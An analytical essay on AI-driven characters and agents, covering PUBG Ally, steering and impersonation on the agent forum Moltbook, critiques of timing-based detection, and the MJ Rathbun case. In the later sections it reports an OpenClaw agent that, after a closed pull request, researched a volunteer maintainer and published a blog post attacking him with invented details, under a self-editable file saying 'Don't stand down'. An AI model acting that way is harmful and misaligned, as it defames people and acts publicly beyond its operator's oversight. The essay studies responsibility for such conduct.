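A character's actions can damage the plot more than his words. Creative Bloq's *New AI game engine wants NPCs to remember what you did* describes a demonstration in which a shopkeeper remembers that a player offered more for a sword the day before, and raises the price. The article points out that such a shopkeeper might eventually refuse to sell the sword, which would end any quest that depends on it. A scripted shopkeeper can also refuse, but only if a developer programs him to.

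Many developers object to generative AI altogether. In the 2026 Game Developers Conference survey, 52 per cent said it was bad for the industry, up from 30 per cent a year earlier. Much of the anger is about jobs and about companies training models on artists' work without permission, so it may not apply equally to characters that run on language models.

### *PUBG Ally* and its maker's account

From 17 to 30 June 2026, KRAFTON ran a public beta of *PUBG Ally*, a teammate driven by a language model, in one of the side modes of its shooting game *PUBG: Battlegrounds*. Two KRAFTON employees explain how the teammate works in an interview on NVIDIA's technical blog. *PUBG Ally* uses NVIDIA's tools, so both companies had a reason to present it well.

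They call Ally a "co-playable character" and say this is a new category, distinct from non-player characters. Ally is still a non-player character in the ordinary sense, because no player controls it. However, their technical description does support the claim that it differs from a character with fixed dialogue. Software turns the player's speech into text, and the game describes the match in words. A language model then produces Ally's replies and picks its actions. This process starts whenever the player speaks or something happens in the match, so Ally can act without an order.

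The model passes each action to the game, where ordinary code presumably handles the details of running and aiming. KRAFTON's stated goal was for Ally to feel more like a real squadmate than a conventional bot.

KRAFTON avoids several of the usual problems. Its model is small and runs on the player's machine, so replies involve no server fees or network delay. A battle royale match also has little written plot for a teammate to spoil. If Ally misunderstands an order, the player may lose the match, but the next one starts afresh.

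## Agents steered by people while they run, and the evidence from Moltbook

A player can give *PUBG Ally* an order during a match and so partly determine what the teammate does next. An operator can also send orders to an agent that appears to be acting alone, and outsiders may never find out.

People write all of a scripted character's behavior in advance, control a puppet while it runs, and give a configured agent only its starting point. Suppose the guard says to the woman with the wet pass, "Go in and dry yourself by the fire." If he follows a script, a developer wrote that line months ago, along with the condition that triggers it. If he is a puppet, somebody in the gatehouse is watching the woman and typing his words while she waits. If he is a configured agent, the operator wrote a paragraph about passes and politeness, and the model generated the line.

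The barman in a tabletop game is a puppet in this sense, because the dungeon master decides during play what he says. A puppet therefore needn't be simple or predictable.

The same guard can be a configured agent at one time and a puppet at another. His operator may leave him alone all week and then send a single message. "Say something kind to her" prompts the guard to speak but lets the model choose the words, while "Say exactly this" leaves the model nothing to decide. It therefore makes more sense to ask who decided a particular action than what kind of guard he is.

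### A forum for agents

Moltbook is a Reddit-style forum meant only for AI agents, which people set up and whose posts they can read. It opened in late January 2026, and most of its agents run on OpenClaw. Within days, agents there seemed to be claiming consciousness, founding a religion about crustaceans and declaring humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

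Others thought people were behind all of it. Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes an *MIT Technology Review* article that describes even the posts written by bots as "more puppetry than autonomy". In the same passage, Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, a company that builds agents for businesses, says that "nothing happens without explicit human direction". The article notes that people have to create the accounts, verify them and write the prompts. But writing a prompt is configuration. If that counted as puppetry, the instructed guard would be a puppet all night, even if the operator wrote one paragraph and then left it alone.

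*When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of manipulation on Moltbook, compares an agent there to a "programmable persona", which is a fair description of a configured agent. In the study's account, the operator's files determine what the agent believes, how it writes and which topics it takes up, but some operators probably give it much more freedom than others.

Moltbook's staff also write part of the agents' instructions. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) explains that when an owner installs a Moltbook add-on in OpenClaw, the add-on tells the agent to fetch a file from Moltbook's server about every 30 minutes and follow the checklist in it. The staff can change what thousands of agents do by editing that file, without contacting the agents' operators.

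The researchers found six such changes in 41 archived snapshots of Moltbook's files. Hard limits, such as a cap on how often agents could post, changed behaviour at once. Advice to upvote good posts had little effect until it became a step in the checklist. Daily posts halved after the staff redesigned the file in early March, but agents were also leaving the forum in large numbers during those weeks, so the redesign may not explain all of the fall.

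This gives people less control than a puppeteer has. They can give the agents new instructions, but they don't know who or what the agents will encounter next.

### Posts that no agent wrote

A person could also post on Moltbook without using a model. An agent identifies itself to the forum with an API key, which works like a password, and whoever holds the key can post their own text under the agent's name. The forum did not prevent this, although according to its documentation people could not write posts directly. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relied on that documentation. The news site 404 Media also found that an exposed database let outsiders post as any agent.

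The security company Wiz found from the same database that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have. Owners had to confirm their agents through a post on X, but that shows only that an agent has an owner, not who writes its posts. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a study of how Moltbook accounts describe themselves, openly leaves the question of who writes the posts unresolved. The busiest account in the study made 6,384 posts in 15 days, which suggests automation, but the researchers did not check that every account was non-human.

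Some of the most famous material was advertising. Fortune (2026) reported that a researcher looked into the most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication and linked two of them to human accounts with something to market.

### Measuring the gaps between posts

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) tried to distinguish steered agents from unsteered ones by the timing of their posts. An OpenClaw agent wakes at regular intervals, and Li took Moltbook's minimum interval to be four hours. An agent left alone should therefore post fairly regularly, while a person who tells it to post immediately will interrupt that rhythm.

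Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the mean gap. If four gaps are each 4 hours, the standard deviation and the coefficient are both 0. If the gaps are 1, 1, 2 and 12 hours, the mean is still 4 hours, but the standard deviation is about 4.6 hours and the coefficient is about 1.2.

The final data cover 14 days and 55,932 accounts, of which 9,838 had posted at least five times, enough for Li to classify them.

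| Coefficient of variation | Li's reading | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

Li had no accounts for which the right answer was known, so the method has to be checked another way. One check is whether irregular accounts also look suspicious in other respects, such as advertising or belonging to throwaway Twitter accounts without followers. They did, slightly, in the first ten days of data, but the association disappeared in the full data, where Cramér's V (0 for no association, 1 for a perfect one) was 0.04 for both content and ownership.

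In the second version of the paper, from February 2026, Li still says in the abstract that the signals converge, but says in the discussion that they are independent. Li interprets the independence as a sign that timing and content measure different things. That is possible, since an agent can advertise on a schedule and a person can dictate a thoughtful post. But the independence also means that the content and ownership of the accounts no longer support the method.

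Li wrote the paper in under three weeks, relied heavily on AI tools for the analysis, and warns that errors may remain.

### An agent that thinks before it posts

Li's paper does not contain the following calculation, which shows what the coefficient would be for an agent that nobody steers. Suppose the agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time, independently of what it did before. The number of wakings from one post to the next then has a mean of 1/p and a standard deviation of √(1−p)/p. Multiplying both by four hours gives:

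mean gap = 4/p

standard deviation = 4√(1−p)/p

coefficient of variation = √(1−p)

The four hours cancel out, so the result is the same for an agent that wakes every 30 minutes. The coefficient is below 0.5 only if 1−p is below 0.25, which means p is above 0.75.

| Chance of posting at each waking | Mean gap | Coefficient | Li's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 hours | 0 | Autonomous |
| 0.9 | 4.4 hours | 0.32 | Autonomous |
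| 0.5 | 8 hours | 0.71 | Mixed |
| 0.1 | 40 hours | 0.95 | Mixed |

An agent counts as autonomous only if it posts more than three out of every four times it wakes, almost regardless of what it finds on the forum. A timer that posts the same sentence every four hours gets a perfect score of 0. An agent that reads the forum and usually decides it has nothing to add falls into the mixed group, even though it makes more of a choice than the timer does.

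Researchers have put such selective agents on Moltbook. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces the instructions for one called SENTINEL, which include "When in doubt, do not act." They also tell it to check whether a post is necessary, accurate and safe, and to stay silent if any answer is no or uncertain. If SENTINEL posted one in every ten times it woke, its coefficient would be about 0.95.

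A coefficient above 1.0 doesn't require human involvement either. Suppose an agent alternates between long active periods, when it posts nine out of every ten times it wakes, and equally long quiet ones, when it posts one time in ten. Its coefficient would be about 2.0, well inside the human-influenced group. The topics being discussed on the forum might be enough to cause this, for instance if the agent's instructions tell it to discuss security and a breach has just made the news. With only five posts, chance alone can also produce a high value.

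The opposite error is also possible, since a person who writes every word but sends the posts at fixed hours would look autonomous. Li mentions this possibility but expects few people to go to the trouble. That may be right for people who chat with their agents now and then, but scheduling posts takes very little effort.

The coefficient is mainly evidence about one of the five questions, what starts the activity. It can't show who chose the words, because a person who types "post something" interrupts the rhythm in the same way as a person who dictates a manifesto.

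### Four accounts and a third of the comments

The best-supported conclusion in Li's paper is that one person was running four accounts with an automated program. In the first ten days of data, these accounts, with names such as EnronEnjoyer and MilkMan, wrote 131,399 comments, 32.4 per cent of the total. Nearly all of their comments with a usable time stamp date from a single day, 5 February. When several of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds.

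Li calls this human manipulation, and somebody presumably did set it up. But nobody could have typed tens of thousands of comments in a day, so the accounts were not puppets in the sense used here. They may not have been agents either, if the program just went down a list of posts and sent each one a comment. Li's two categories, autonomous and human-influenced accounts, don't cover a person who writes a program and leaves it running, as a game developer does.

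### The shutdown

After the breach, Moltbook went offline and cancelled every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li treats this as a natural experiment and as the main support for the timing method. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had coefficients above 1.0, compared with 36.9 per cent overall.

The figure of 36.9 per cent comes from Li's earlier round, which covered ten days and included accounts with only three posts. In that round, 2,877 of 7,807 accounts were above 1.0. In the final data, the share was 54.8 per cent. Li doesn't say whether the 87.7 per cent also comes from the earlier round. If it does, the comparison is at least consistent. Against a base rate of 54.8 per cent, the difference would shrink from 51 percentage points to 33, which is still large.

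More seriously, the shutdown itself makes an account look irregular. Suppose an agent posted exactly every four hours for the whole 14 days, except while the forum was down for 44 hours. It would have 72 gaps of 4 hours and one of 44. The mean gap would be about 4.5 hours, the standard deviation about 4.6 and the coefficient of variation 1.02, so Li's method would label this regular agent human-influenced. Li removed gaps shorter than one second but describes no correction for the shutdown.

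Every account that posted before the shutdown and again within six hours of the restart has this long gap in its record, unlike accounts that never came back or that joined later. The early returners could therefore have had higher coefficients than the rest even if nobody had steered any of them.

The length of the shutdown is also unclear. Li gives it as 44 hours, but Li's start and end times, 17:35 on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, are 68 hours apart. With a gap of 68 hours, the regular agent's coefficient would be about 1.6. Li also counts 101 comments by the four busy accounts on 2 February, when the forum should have been offline. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a spike in activity on 1 and 2 February.

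Even with perfect data, the order in which agents returned would be hard to interpret, because a person had to reconnect every agent, including those that then ran for weeks on their own. The first agents to return had attentive owners, but attentive owners don't necessarily tell their agents what to post.

The autonomous share also varied widely with the period Li examined. In shorter stretches of the data, it ranged from 9.2 per cent before the shutdown to 47.9 per cent after it. Li attributes the changes partly to new accounts and partly to longer records revealing more irregularity. The 15.3 per cent figure therefore can't be read as the share of Moltbook's agents that were acting without a person.

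### Where the viral stories began

Li also looked for the first post in each of six stories that had made headlines. The accounts that started three of them (the claims of consciousness, the crustacean religion and the promotion of cryptocurrency) had coefficients above 1.0. The account behind the first anti-human manifesto scored 0.88, in the mixed range. The accounts that started the other two stories, about a secret language and agents' fondness for the phrase "my human", had posted too rarely to classify.

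Li concludes that no viral story came from a clearly autonomous agent. The count is correct, but only four of the six accounts could have been autonomous by this measure. In the earlier round, 26.5 per cent of accounts fell below 0.5, so the chance that four accounts drawn at random from that round would include no autonomous one is 0.735⁴, or about 29 per cent. With the final share of 15.3 per cent, the chance is about 51 per cent. The result would therefore be unsurprising even if human steering had nothing to do with the viral stories.

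Li found the first posts by keyword search, and the keywords for consciousness included "awareness" and "existence". The earliest match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, so whoever wrote it may not have started the story that newspapers reported.

The religion's founding post announced that "63 Prophet seats remain", and Li considers such deliberate absurdity typical of human writing. But language models have learned from a great deal of satire and science fiction, so they can easily produce a mock religion. Fortune makes a similar point about the supposed secret language, which is that the training data probably included coverage of an earlier experiment in which Facebook's bots were said to have invented one.

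Li's explanation of "my human" is more convincing. Moltbook's add-on included the suggestion to "share something you helped your human with today". "My human" appeared in 17.2 per cent of posts before the shutdown and in 7.0 per cent afterwards. The agents and their owners need not have thought of the idea themselves, because it was in the forum's instructions.

The anti-human posts fell from 0.43 to 0.14 per cent over the same period, and Li takes this to mean that people had been sustaining them. That is about a threefold fall, but the same paper elsewhere reports a sevenfold one. The mix of accounts changed considerably after the restart, and advertising increased, so posts other than advertisements could have become rarer even if no one had dictated them earlier.

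None of this shows that the viral posts were autonomous. Several screenshots led back to people, and posting by hand was easy, but the timing data add little to that evidence.

### What later studies found

Zerhoudi and colleagues followed Moltbook for 40 days and measured the timing of posts and comments by the 100 most active accounts that were still going at the end. Ninety-nine had a coefficient of at least 0.7, but the researchers took them to be automated because many acted in rapid bursts and then fell silent. One account performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of about a hundredth of a second. By Li's reasoning, irregular timing suggests a person, but no person could have operated these accounts by hand. The accounts are extreme cases, and Li left comments out partly to avoid such bursts, but they show that automated accounts can have irregular timing.

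Speed is better evidence than regularity that a person isn't steering an agent as it runs. Among posts that received a comment, the median time to the first comment was 55 seconds, and a tenth of first comments came within about 6 seconds. Hardly anyone can read a post and type a reply in 6 seconds, but a script can, so speed can't distinguish a script from a configured agent. Distinguishing them requires checking whether replies depend on the content of the posts, and comments on Moltbook shared very few words with the posts they answered.

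Luo and colleagues compared 10,659 agents with their owners' Twitter accounts on 43 features, such as topics, mood and punctuation, and found a weak but widespread resemblance. The correlation for talk about cryptocurrency, for example, was 0.17, where 1 is perfect. The resemblance was about as strong among agents without a public description of themselves. The researchers think the agents probably picked up their owners' interests and habits while doing other work for them. If so, an owner can influence a post without writing an instruction about it or knowing that the agent would post.

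The researchers could not see the agents' private files, and posts that an owner typed by hand would also sound like him. Their best evidence against widespread dictation is that more than a third of the agents revealed something personal about their owner, and a classifier judged nearly half of the revealing posts to be negative or mocking. One agent wrote that its owner was broke and that the courts had seized his bank accounts. A model can invent such details, and a few owners might dictate them as a joke, but it seems unlikely that thousands of owners did.

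In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) argue that an outside observer cannot tell whether an agent produced a particular post on its own or followed its operator's instructions. For any post an agent produced on its own, a private instruction could have led to the same text at the same time. Such instructions can range from "be helpful" to the exact words, place and hour of a post. The researchers allow one exception. If an agent responds to unexpected news faster than a person could have written an instruction, the response probably came from the agent, but a slow response doesn't show whether the agent or its operator was responsible.

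They present this as a conjecture, and it shows that both explanations are possible, not that they are equally likely. An observer who sees a hundred different replies to a hundred different posts, each within seconds, has good reason to doubt that someone dictated them. A single manifesto posted when little else is happening provides much less evidence. Publishing the agents' system prompts would help, but only the operator's own records would show whether the operator sent the agent a message just before the post.

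## What the instructions explain in the MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent that called itself MJ Rathbun attacked a volunteer programmer by name on its public blog. Its operator later published the agent's SOUL.md and described the messages they had sent it. People have argued since about how much the operator had to do with the attack.

### A closed contribution

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. It has about 130 million downloads a month. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) explains that the maintainers were receiving a lot of poor code written with AI, so they required every contribution to have a human behind it who could show that they understood the code.

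Shambaugh had found a way to make a small part of the library faster. He wrote the idea up as an exercise for newcomers instead of changing the code himself, though he says the write-up took longer than the change would have. An account called crabby-rathbun then submitted the change as a pull request, a proposal that maintainers can accept or close, and Shambaugh closed it. Willison (2026), in *12th February 2026*, thought the code was clearly AI-generated and noticed a row of crustacean emoji in the account's profile, which suggested OpenClaw.

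The agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words, dated 11 February and titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It had gone through Shambaugh's past contributions and searched for him elsewhere online. In the post, it called him insecure, accused him of hypocrisy and prejudice, and presented some invented details as fact. In a second post, it listed lessons from the affair, including "Fight back". The agent later apologised and went on submitting code to other projects.

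About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly in places where people had followed a link straight to its blog. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they would not have accepted the code from a human either.

### What the operator described

The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. In the statement Shambaugh quotes, they call the project "a kind of social experiment" to see whether an agent could help with scientific software. They ran it on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts so it could not leak their personal data. They also switched between models from several companies, which meant no company could see everything the agent did.

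The agent's task was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and submit the fixes. The operator told it to set its own timers for nearly everything, including checking whether anyone had mentioned it. The operator also told it to blog often about its work, so that the operator could read the blog instead of getting messages, and to document its activity on GitHub, where matplotlib's developers work.

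From then on, by their own account, the operator mostly sent replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on one of its requests, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". When it reported that people disliked the post about Shambaugh, the operator told it to "act more professional".

These orders explain why the agent wrote a post at all. The closed pull request was the kind of event it was supposed to blog about, so nobody had to suggest Shambaugh as a subject. Similarly, if the guard at the town gate had to post a notice every evening about his dealings with travellers, he would eventually post one about a quarrel. The orders don't explain why the agent's report became an attack, and most people have looked for that explanation in SOUL.md.

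### The file and the template

Skills421's *Interview with creator of OpenClaw* reproduces OpenClaw's default SOUL.md template as it stood in February 2026, and *SOUL.md* (2026) is a copy from 2 March. The opening lines are the same in both. The table compares the default with the file that MJ Rathbun's operator released.

| Subject | Default template | MJ Rathbun's file |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | "You're becoming someone." | "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" |
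| Opinions | "Have opinions." | "Have strong opinions." |
| Disagreement | "You're allowed to disagree" | "Don't stand down." |
| Public actions | "Be careful with external actions" | Nothing |
| Asking first | "When in doubt, ask before acting externally." | Nothing |
| Manners | "Remember you're a guest." | "Don't be an asshole." |
| Free speech | Nothing | "Champion Free Speech." |
| Changes to the file | "This file is yours to evolve." | The same |

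The February copy already has the warning about external actions, but the advice to ask first comes from a later copy of OpenClaw's template. Another version reads, "Check before public or outbound actions nobody asked for." Even that instruction might not have stopped the post, because the operator had asked for a blog.

The addition most relevant to the attack is "Don't stand down", followed by an instruction not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you". An agent with that line is more likely to treat a closed request as bullying. The missing advice probably mattered less than the table suggests, because even with the default file, the agent would have had an operator who kept telling it not to ask.

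Neither file contains an instruction to attack a person. MJ Rathbun's file includes the advice "Charm over cruelty", and under the heading "The Only Real Rule" it forbids the agent to be an asshole, so the agent arguably broke its only real rule. The same short paragraph ends with "Everything else is fair game."

Shambaugh is struck by how ordinary the file is. People who want a model to misbehave usually need a jailbreak, wording designed to get around its training, but this file contains none. He quotes another blogger, Theahura, who calls it "a very tame configuration".

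### From a stubborn character to an attack

Shambaugh also writes that it is easy to see how an agent with these lines would produce such a rant. It is easy in hindsight, but the file fits other outcomes just as well. An agent told not to stand down could have argued for its code under the closed request or asked the other maintainers for a second opinion. Only repeated runs with and without "Don't stand down" could show how much the line contributed, and outsiders can't repeat the episode exactly because the operator has not said which model was running that day.

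Training probably explains much of the behavior that the instructions don't. A commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, pointed out that people in open-source projects have long written furious posts about maintainers who rejected their work. When the file describes a proud programmer who never backs down, the model can draw on many examples of how such a person reacts to rejection.

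Another commenter there argued that the agent's values were fairly normal, since many people approve of calling out discrimination and model developers reward it. In the commenter's view, the agent's mistake was misjudging what had happened. That is partly right. Shambaugh did close the request because it came from an AI, but his reason was that the exercise was meant to teach people. The agent attributed the decision to insecurity instead. A file that called the agent a "God" and told it "you're right" can't have made it more likely to check its judgment.

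### Three explanations and their odds

All of this assumes the agent wrote the post without being told to. Shambaugh gives his personal odds for each of three possibilities.

| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds |
|---|---|
| The agent acted alone, and the operator neither ordered nor approved the post | 75% |
| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% |
| A human wrote the post, or got it from a chatbot, and posed as an agent | 5% |

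For the first, he points out that the pull request, the attack and the apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity. The agent researched him and wrote two posts of about a thousand words faster than a person could have. The posts read like AI writing, whereas the operator's statement rambles and has spelling mistakes. The statement also uses curly apostrophes, while the posts use straight ones. The agent attacked nobody else, and nobody had much reason to expect the story to spread.

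For the second, he notes that the operator is anonymous, could have sent the agent a message at any time in those 59 hours, and might have wanted attention. Someone launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story going viral, though Shambaugh suspects unconnected opportunists. For the third, he notes that no such attack had happened before and cites an estimate that humans were responsible for 54 per cent of activity on Moltbook. That estimate was based on irregular posting times, which are poor evidence of a human author.

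Most of the evidence for the first explanation counts only against the third, a human impostor. A person can't research and write that quickly, but a person can type "write a post about this man" in a few seconds and leave the agent to do the work. The agent would produce the post just as quickly, with the same style and apostrophes. If the evidence ruled out a human impostor completely, the probabilities of the first two explanations would rise only to about 79 per cent (75 ÷ 95) and 21 per cent (20 ÷ 95).

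Little other evidence separates those two explanations. The post stayed up after the apology, which suggests that nobody was supervising, but an operator who enjoyed the quarrel would have left it up too. The agent commented on GitHub that its operator had corrected it only afterwards, but a model can write that whether or not it is true. Willison thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do by itself, but added that an operator could easily prompt one to do it. Shambaugh's preference for the first explanation is reasonable, since the standing orders and the file were enough to make such a post possible, but the evidence is also consistent with odds much closer to even.

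The truth may also lie between the two. The agent may have reported that Shambaugh had closed its request and got the operator's usual answer, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator would then have told the agent to respond without choosing how.

### The operator's word

A reader of Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), a short post about the case, commented that nobody could know whether the agent was autonomous without seeing the prompt. The operator has published SOUL.md but not the message log, which would distinguish the first explanation from the second. Shambaugh accepts that the whole statement, including SOUL.md, may be invented.

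The agent published its own copy of the file, which matches the operator's except that the last few lines are missing. The match rules out a careless forgery, but a careful one is still possible because the operator could post to the agent's blog. The match also doesn't show what the file contained on 11 February, since the agent could have edited it before or after the attack.

A key sentence of the operator's statement is garbled. As Shambaugh reproduces it, the operator denies ordering an attack, then writes "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", and then denies having read the post beforehand. Read literally, the middle part is an admission that the operator directed the agent's response. A missing "not" is much more likely, because the operator is denying things before and after it and elsewhere describes telling the agent to respond however it wanted. The Decoder's *The operator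 behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also treats the statement as a denial. But the statement is weak evidence, because nobody can check it and it needs a correction to mean what the operator presumably intended.

### Who wrote "Don't stand down"?

Shambaugh divides his first explanation into two versions. In 1-A, the operator wrote the file more or less as published, and the attack was a predictable result of carelessness. In 1-B, the agent's own edits made the file more combative, so chance played a larger part, and another agent with the same starting text might have been harmless. He thinks what happened was between the two.

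The spelling in some lines favours 1-A, because language models rarely write "Your a scientific programming God!" or "1st ammendment". In support of 1-B, Shambaugh notes that many other lines sound like AI writing and that the default file includes an invitation for the agent to edit it. In a passage quoted on Hacker News, the operator says they can't tell which version of the model introduced or changed "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". They assume that the agent's early visits to Moltbook caused some of the changes.

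Another possible source is OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide*, which Shambaugh does not discuss. It contains the ready-made message that asks an agent to rewrite its file, and much of MJ Rathbun's file follows that message closely. Both include "Brevity is mandatory", forbid the same three opening phrases, and recommend swearing "when it lands". The message also tells the agent to delete every rule that "sounds corporate", which could be how the advice to ask first disappeared.

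The pronouns also fit this. In the message, the user says, "If I'm about to do something dumb, say so". MJ Rathbun's file has "If you're about to do something dumb, I'll say so", which an agent might write if it put the user's request into its own words. A person could have made the same change, and the guide is undated, so it may be later than the file. But if the operator did paste in that message, the lines that sound like AI writing are not evidence of slow drift, because the agent would have written them all at once, on request, from a text by OpenClaw's developers.

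The message doesn't account for the "God", for "Don't stand down" or for free speech. The misspelling suggests that a human wrote at least the free-speech line, one of the two lines the operator says they can't trace. Either a human or the agent could have written "Don't stand down". The agent wrote of the file, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me." An OpenClaw agent keeps nothing between sessions except its files, so it had no better way of knowing than an outsider.

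### What a script's author would owe

Suppose a developer gives the gate guard this rule: "If the town clerk rejects a pass, pin up a notice that says the clerk is a petty tyrant." A year later, the clerk rejects a pass and the guard pins up the notice while the developer is asleep. The developer wrote the insult and specified its target and trigger, so they owe the clerk the same as if they had pinned it up themselves. If the developer had meant to name a villain in the story but typed the wrong name, they would not have intended to insult the clerk. They would still owe a correction and a repaired script, because anyone who read the rule could have seen the mistake.

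If the statement is true, MJ Rathbun's operator wrote instructions that contained no insult and did not name Shambaugh or any other target. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the difficulty of assigning responsibility in such cases in *The responsibility gap* (2004), long before these agents existed. People normally hold the operator of a machine responsible because the operator knows how it will behave and can control it. When a machine learns as it runs, neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. Matthias argued that it is then unfair to blame either of them, and since the machine can't take the blame itself, nobody is responsible.

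His argument fits 1-B best. The model's weights stayed fixed while the agent worked, but an agent that rewrites its own instructions still changes with experience, in ways its operator might not expect.

The usual reply is that the operator made other decisions, including that the agent could publish without anyone reading its posts first, that it should blog about its dealings with real people, and that it should stop asking. Someone who gives a program a disposition and then leaves it unwatched is responsible for the kinds of harm that could be expected to follow, even if they didn't foresee the particular case. Some commenters on Hacker News go further and hold whoever runs a program responsible for everything it does, arguing that anyone who doesn't trust a program needn't run it.

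The milder reply depends on what the operator could have expected. In their favour, Shambaugh knew of no earlier attack of this kind. Their statement, as quoted in another Hacker News thread, said that "At worst, maintainers can close the PR and block the account", which shows they had thought about wasting people's time but not about damaging anyone's name. One commenter contrasts this with the operator's use of an isolated machine and separate accounts. The operator took the risk of misbehaviour seriously enough to protect themselves from it, so they can hardly call misbehaviour towards others unimaginable. Even without foreseeing 1,100 words about Shambaugh, they could have expected that an agent told to push back, publish often and not ask would sooner or later publish something unfair about somebody.

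The operator's responsibility is clearest after the attack. Once the agent had reported the complaints, the operator no longer had to predict what it would do. They could have taken the post down, corrected the invented details and stopped the agent that afternoon. By their own account, they sent one short message, and the agent ran for six more days. Even Matthias's argument does not excuse this, because they knew what had happened and had control of the agent.

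The operator eventually apologised, writing, "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." Many commenters objected to the "if", since Shambaugh had already described the harm. They disagreed about whether the operator should also tell him their name. Some feared that an online mob would go after anyone who came forward, and one suggested that the operator identify themselves to Shambaugh alone. He would have learned more about what happened from the message log and the old versions of SOUL.md, with personal details removed, than from a name.

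OpenClaw's developers also contributed by writing software that lets an agent edit its own character, as did the company that trained the model that produced the post. It is hard to say how much either is to blame without knowing which model it was. The operator also kept switching between providers, which made it harder for any of them to notice a problem.

### Finding someone to hold responsible

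An argument about what the operator owes does little to help Shambaugh if nobody can find the operator. Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh wrote that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for it in theory, but that in practice nobody can find out whose computer it runs on. California's rule against blaming an AI's autonomy, for instance, helps only plaintiffs who know whom to sue. A defamation claim would also need false statements of fact, and commenters disagreed about whether the post contained any. "Insecure" is an opinion, but the invented details might count as false statements of fact.

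Another weakness of punishing operators afterwards, raised in the same discussions, is that a teenager with three dollars can't pay for a billion dollars' worth of damage. Some people would therefore prefer rules that apply before an agent starts. One commenter expected that agents would eventually have to identify the person they act for. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of agents running in realistic conditions, calls for protocols on who is responsible when such systems cause harm.

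Professions with a register of members may find this easier. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* supposes that actuaries would quickly identify and discipline a colleague whose agent wrote articles or sat exams for them. Open-source projects have no such register because they accept work from strangers under invented names.

Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the agent's account visible as a public record. The account became inactive soon after the operator came forward. The AI Incident Database's entry for the case, *Incident 1373* (2026), still lists the deployer as unknown.

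## The argument that a configured agent is only a longer script

One reason for blaming people for everything their agents do is the belief that an agent decides nothing itself. On this view, MJ Rathbun and the instructed guard at the gate differ from a scripted character only in the length of the script. The argument has three premises:

1. Everything an agent does results from weights, code and instructions that people made.
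2. If something results from what people made, those people decided it.
3. Behaviour that people decided in advance is scripted.

It follows that a configured agent is scripted, provided that "decided" means the same thing in the second premise as in the third.

### What people did not make

The first premise leaves out the agent's surroundings. The guard asks the woman about her ruined pass partly because it rained that morning, and no person caused the rain. The model's input also includes whatever travellers say, none of which the operator wrote.

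This objection is weak because it applies equally to the scripted guard, who says "Halt" only when a traveller arrives. A defender of the argument can therefore narrow the premise to what people did make, which is everything that determines the agent's response to each possible situation. For a state machine, that is a table of 24 entries. For the instructed guard, it is the model's weights, the operator's paragraph and the program around them, plus some randomness. Even the line about hurt children that a guard might add to his own file fits the narrower premise, because his tendency to write such a line came from the weights.

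A second objection is that nobody wrote the weights, since training produced them from data and rewards the model developer chose. But a dog breeder makes a new breed by choosing which animals to mate, though no breeder could write down a sheepdog's instincts. In that sense the model developer made the weights, with the unwitting help of millions of people whose writing went into the training data.

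The narrowed premise is acceptable. But "made" no longer implies that anyone knew what they were making, and the second premise holds only if they knew at least something about it.

### Causing an outcome and deciding it

A town council builds a bridge, and two strangers meet on it and marry. The council helped cause the marriage, but it did not decide that they should marry.

People can decide a case by considering it or by adopting a rule that covers it. The scripted guard's developer never thought about wet passes, but rule 2 covers them. Similarly, the programmer of a pocket calculator never thought about 4,817 × 236 but adopted the rules of multiplication, and anyone who knows them can work out that the answer is 1,136,812.

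The case of the girl with the bleeding leg is different, because the operator's rule, "Let in only people who carry a pass", covers her and keeps her out. Yet with the made-up odds used earlier, the guard opens the gate three times in ten. When he does, the operator has helped cause it, even though the operator's only decision on the matter was to keep the gate shut. The model developer may have trained the model on a general principle about helping people in danger. If so, that principle conflicts with the operator's rule, and neither the developer nor the operator settled which should take priority at a town gate.

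An operator doesn't decide how the guard treats the girl just by using the model. A defender might reply that the weights are a rule covering every case, and that whoever uses the model adopts it. But nobody can tell from the weights how that rule applies to the girl without doing the billions of calculations, which amounts to running the guard. The operator is more like someone who signs a contract in a language she can't read, and who may well be bound by terms she didn't decide. Rejecting the second premise therefore doesn't excuse operators from responsibility.

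### Lovelace's remark and Turing's replies

The mathematician Ada Lovelace made a similar claim about machines in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. But she also explained in the notes that people didn't need to work out a formula beforehand and know the result, as long as they knew the series of operations for solving it.

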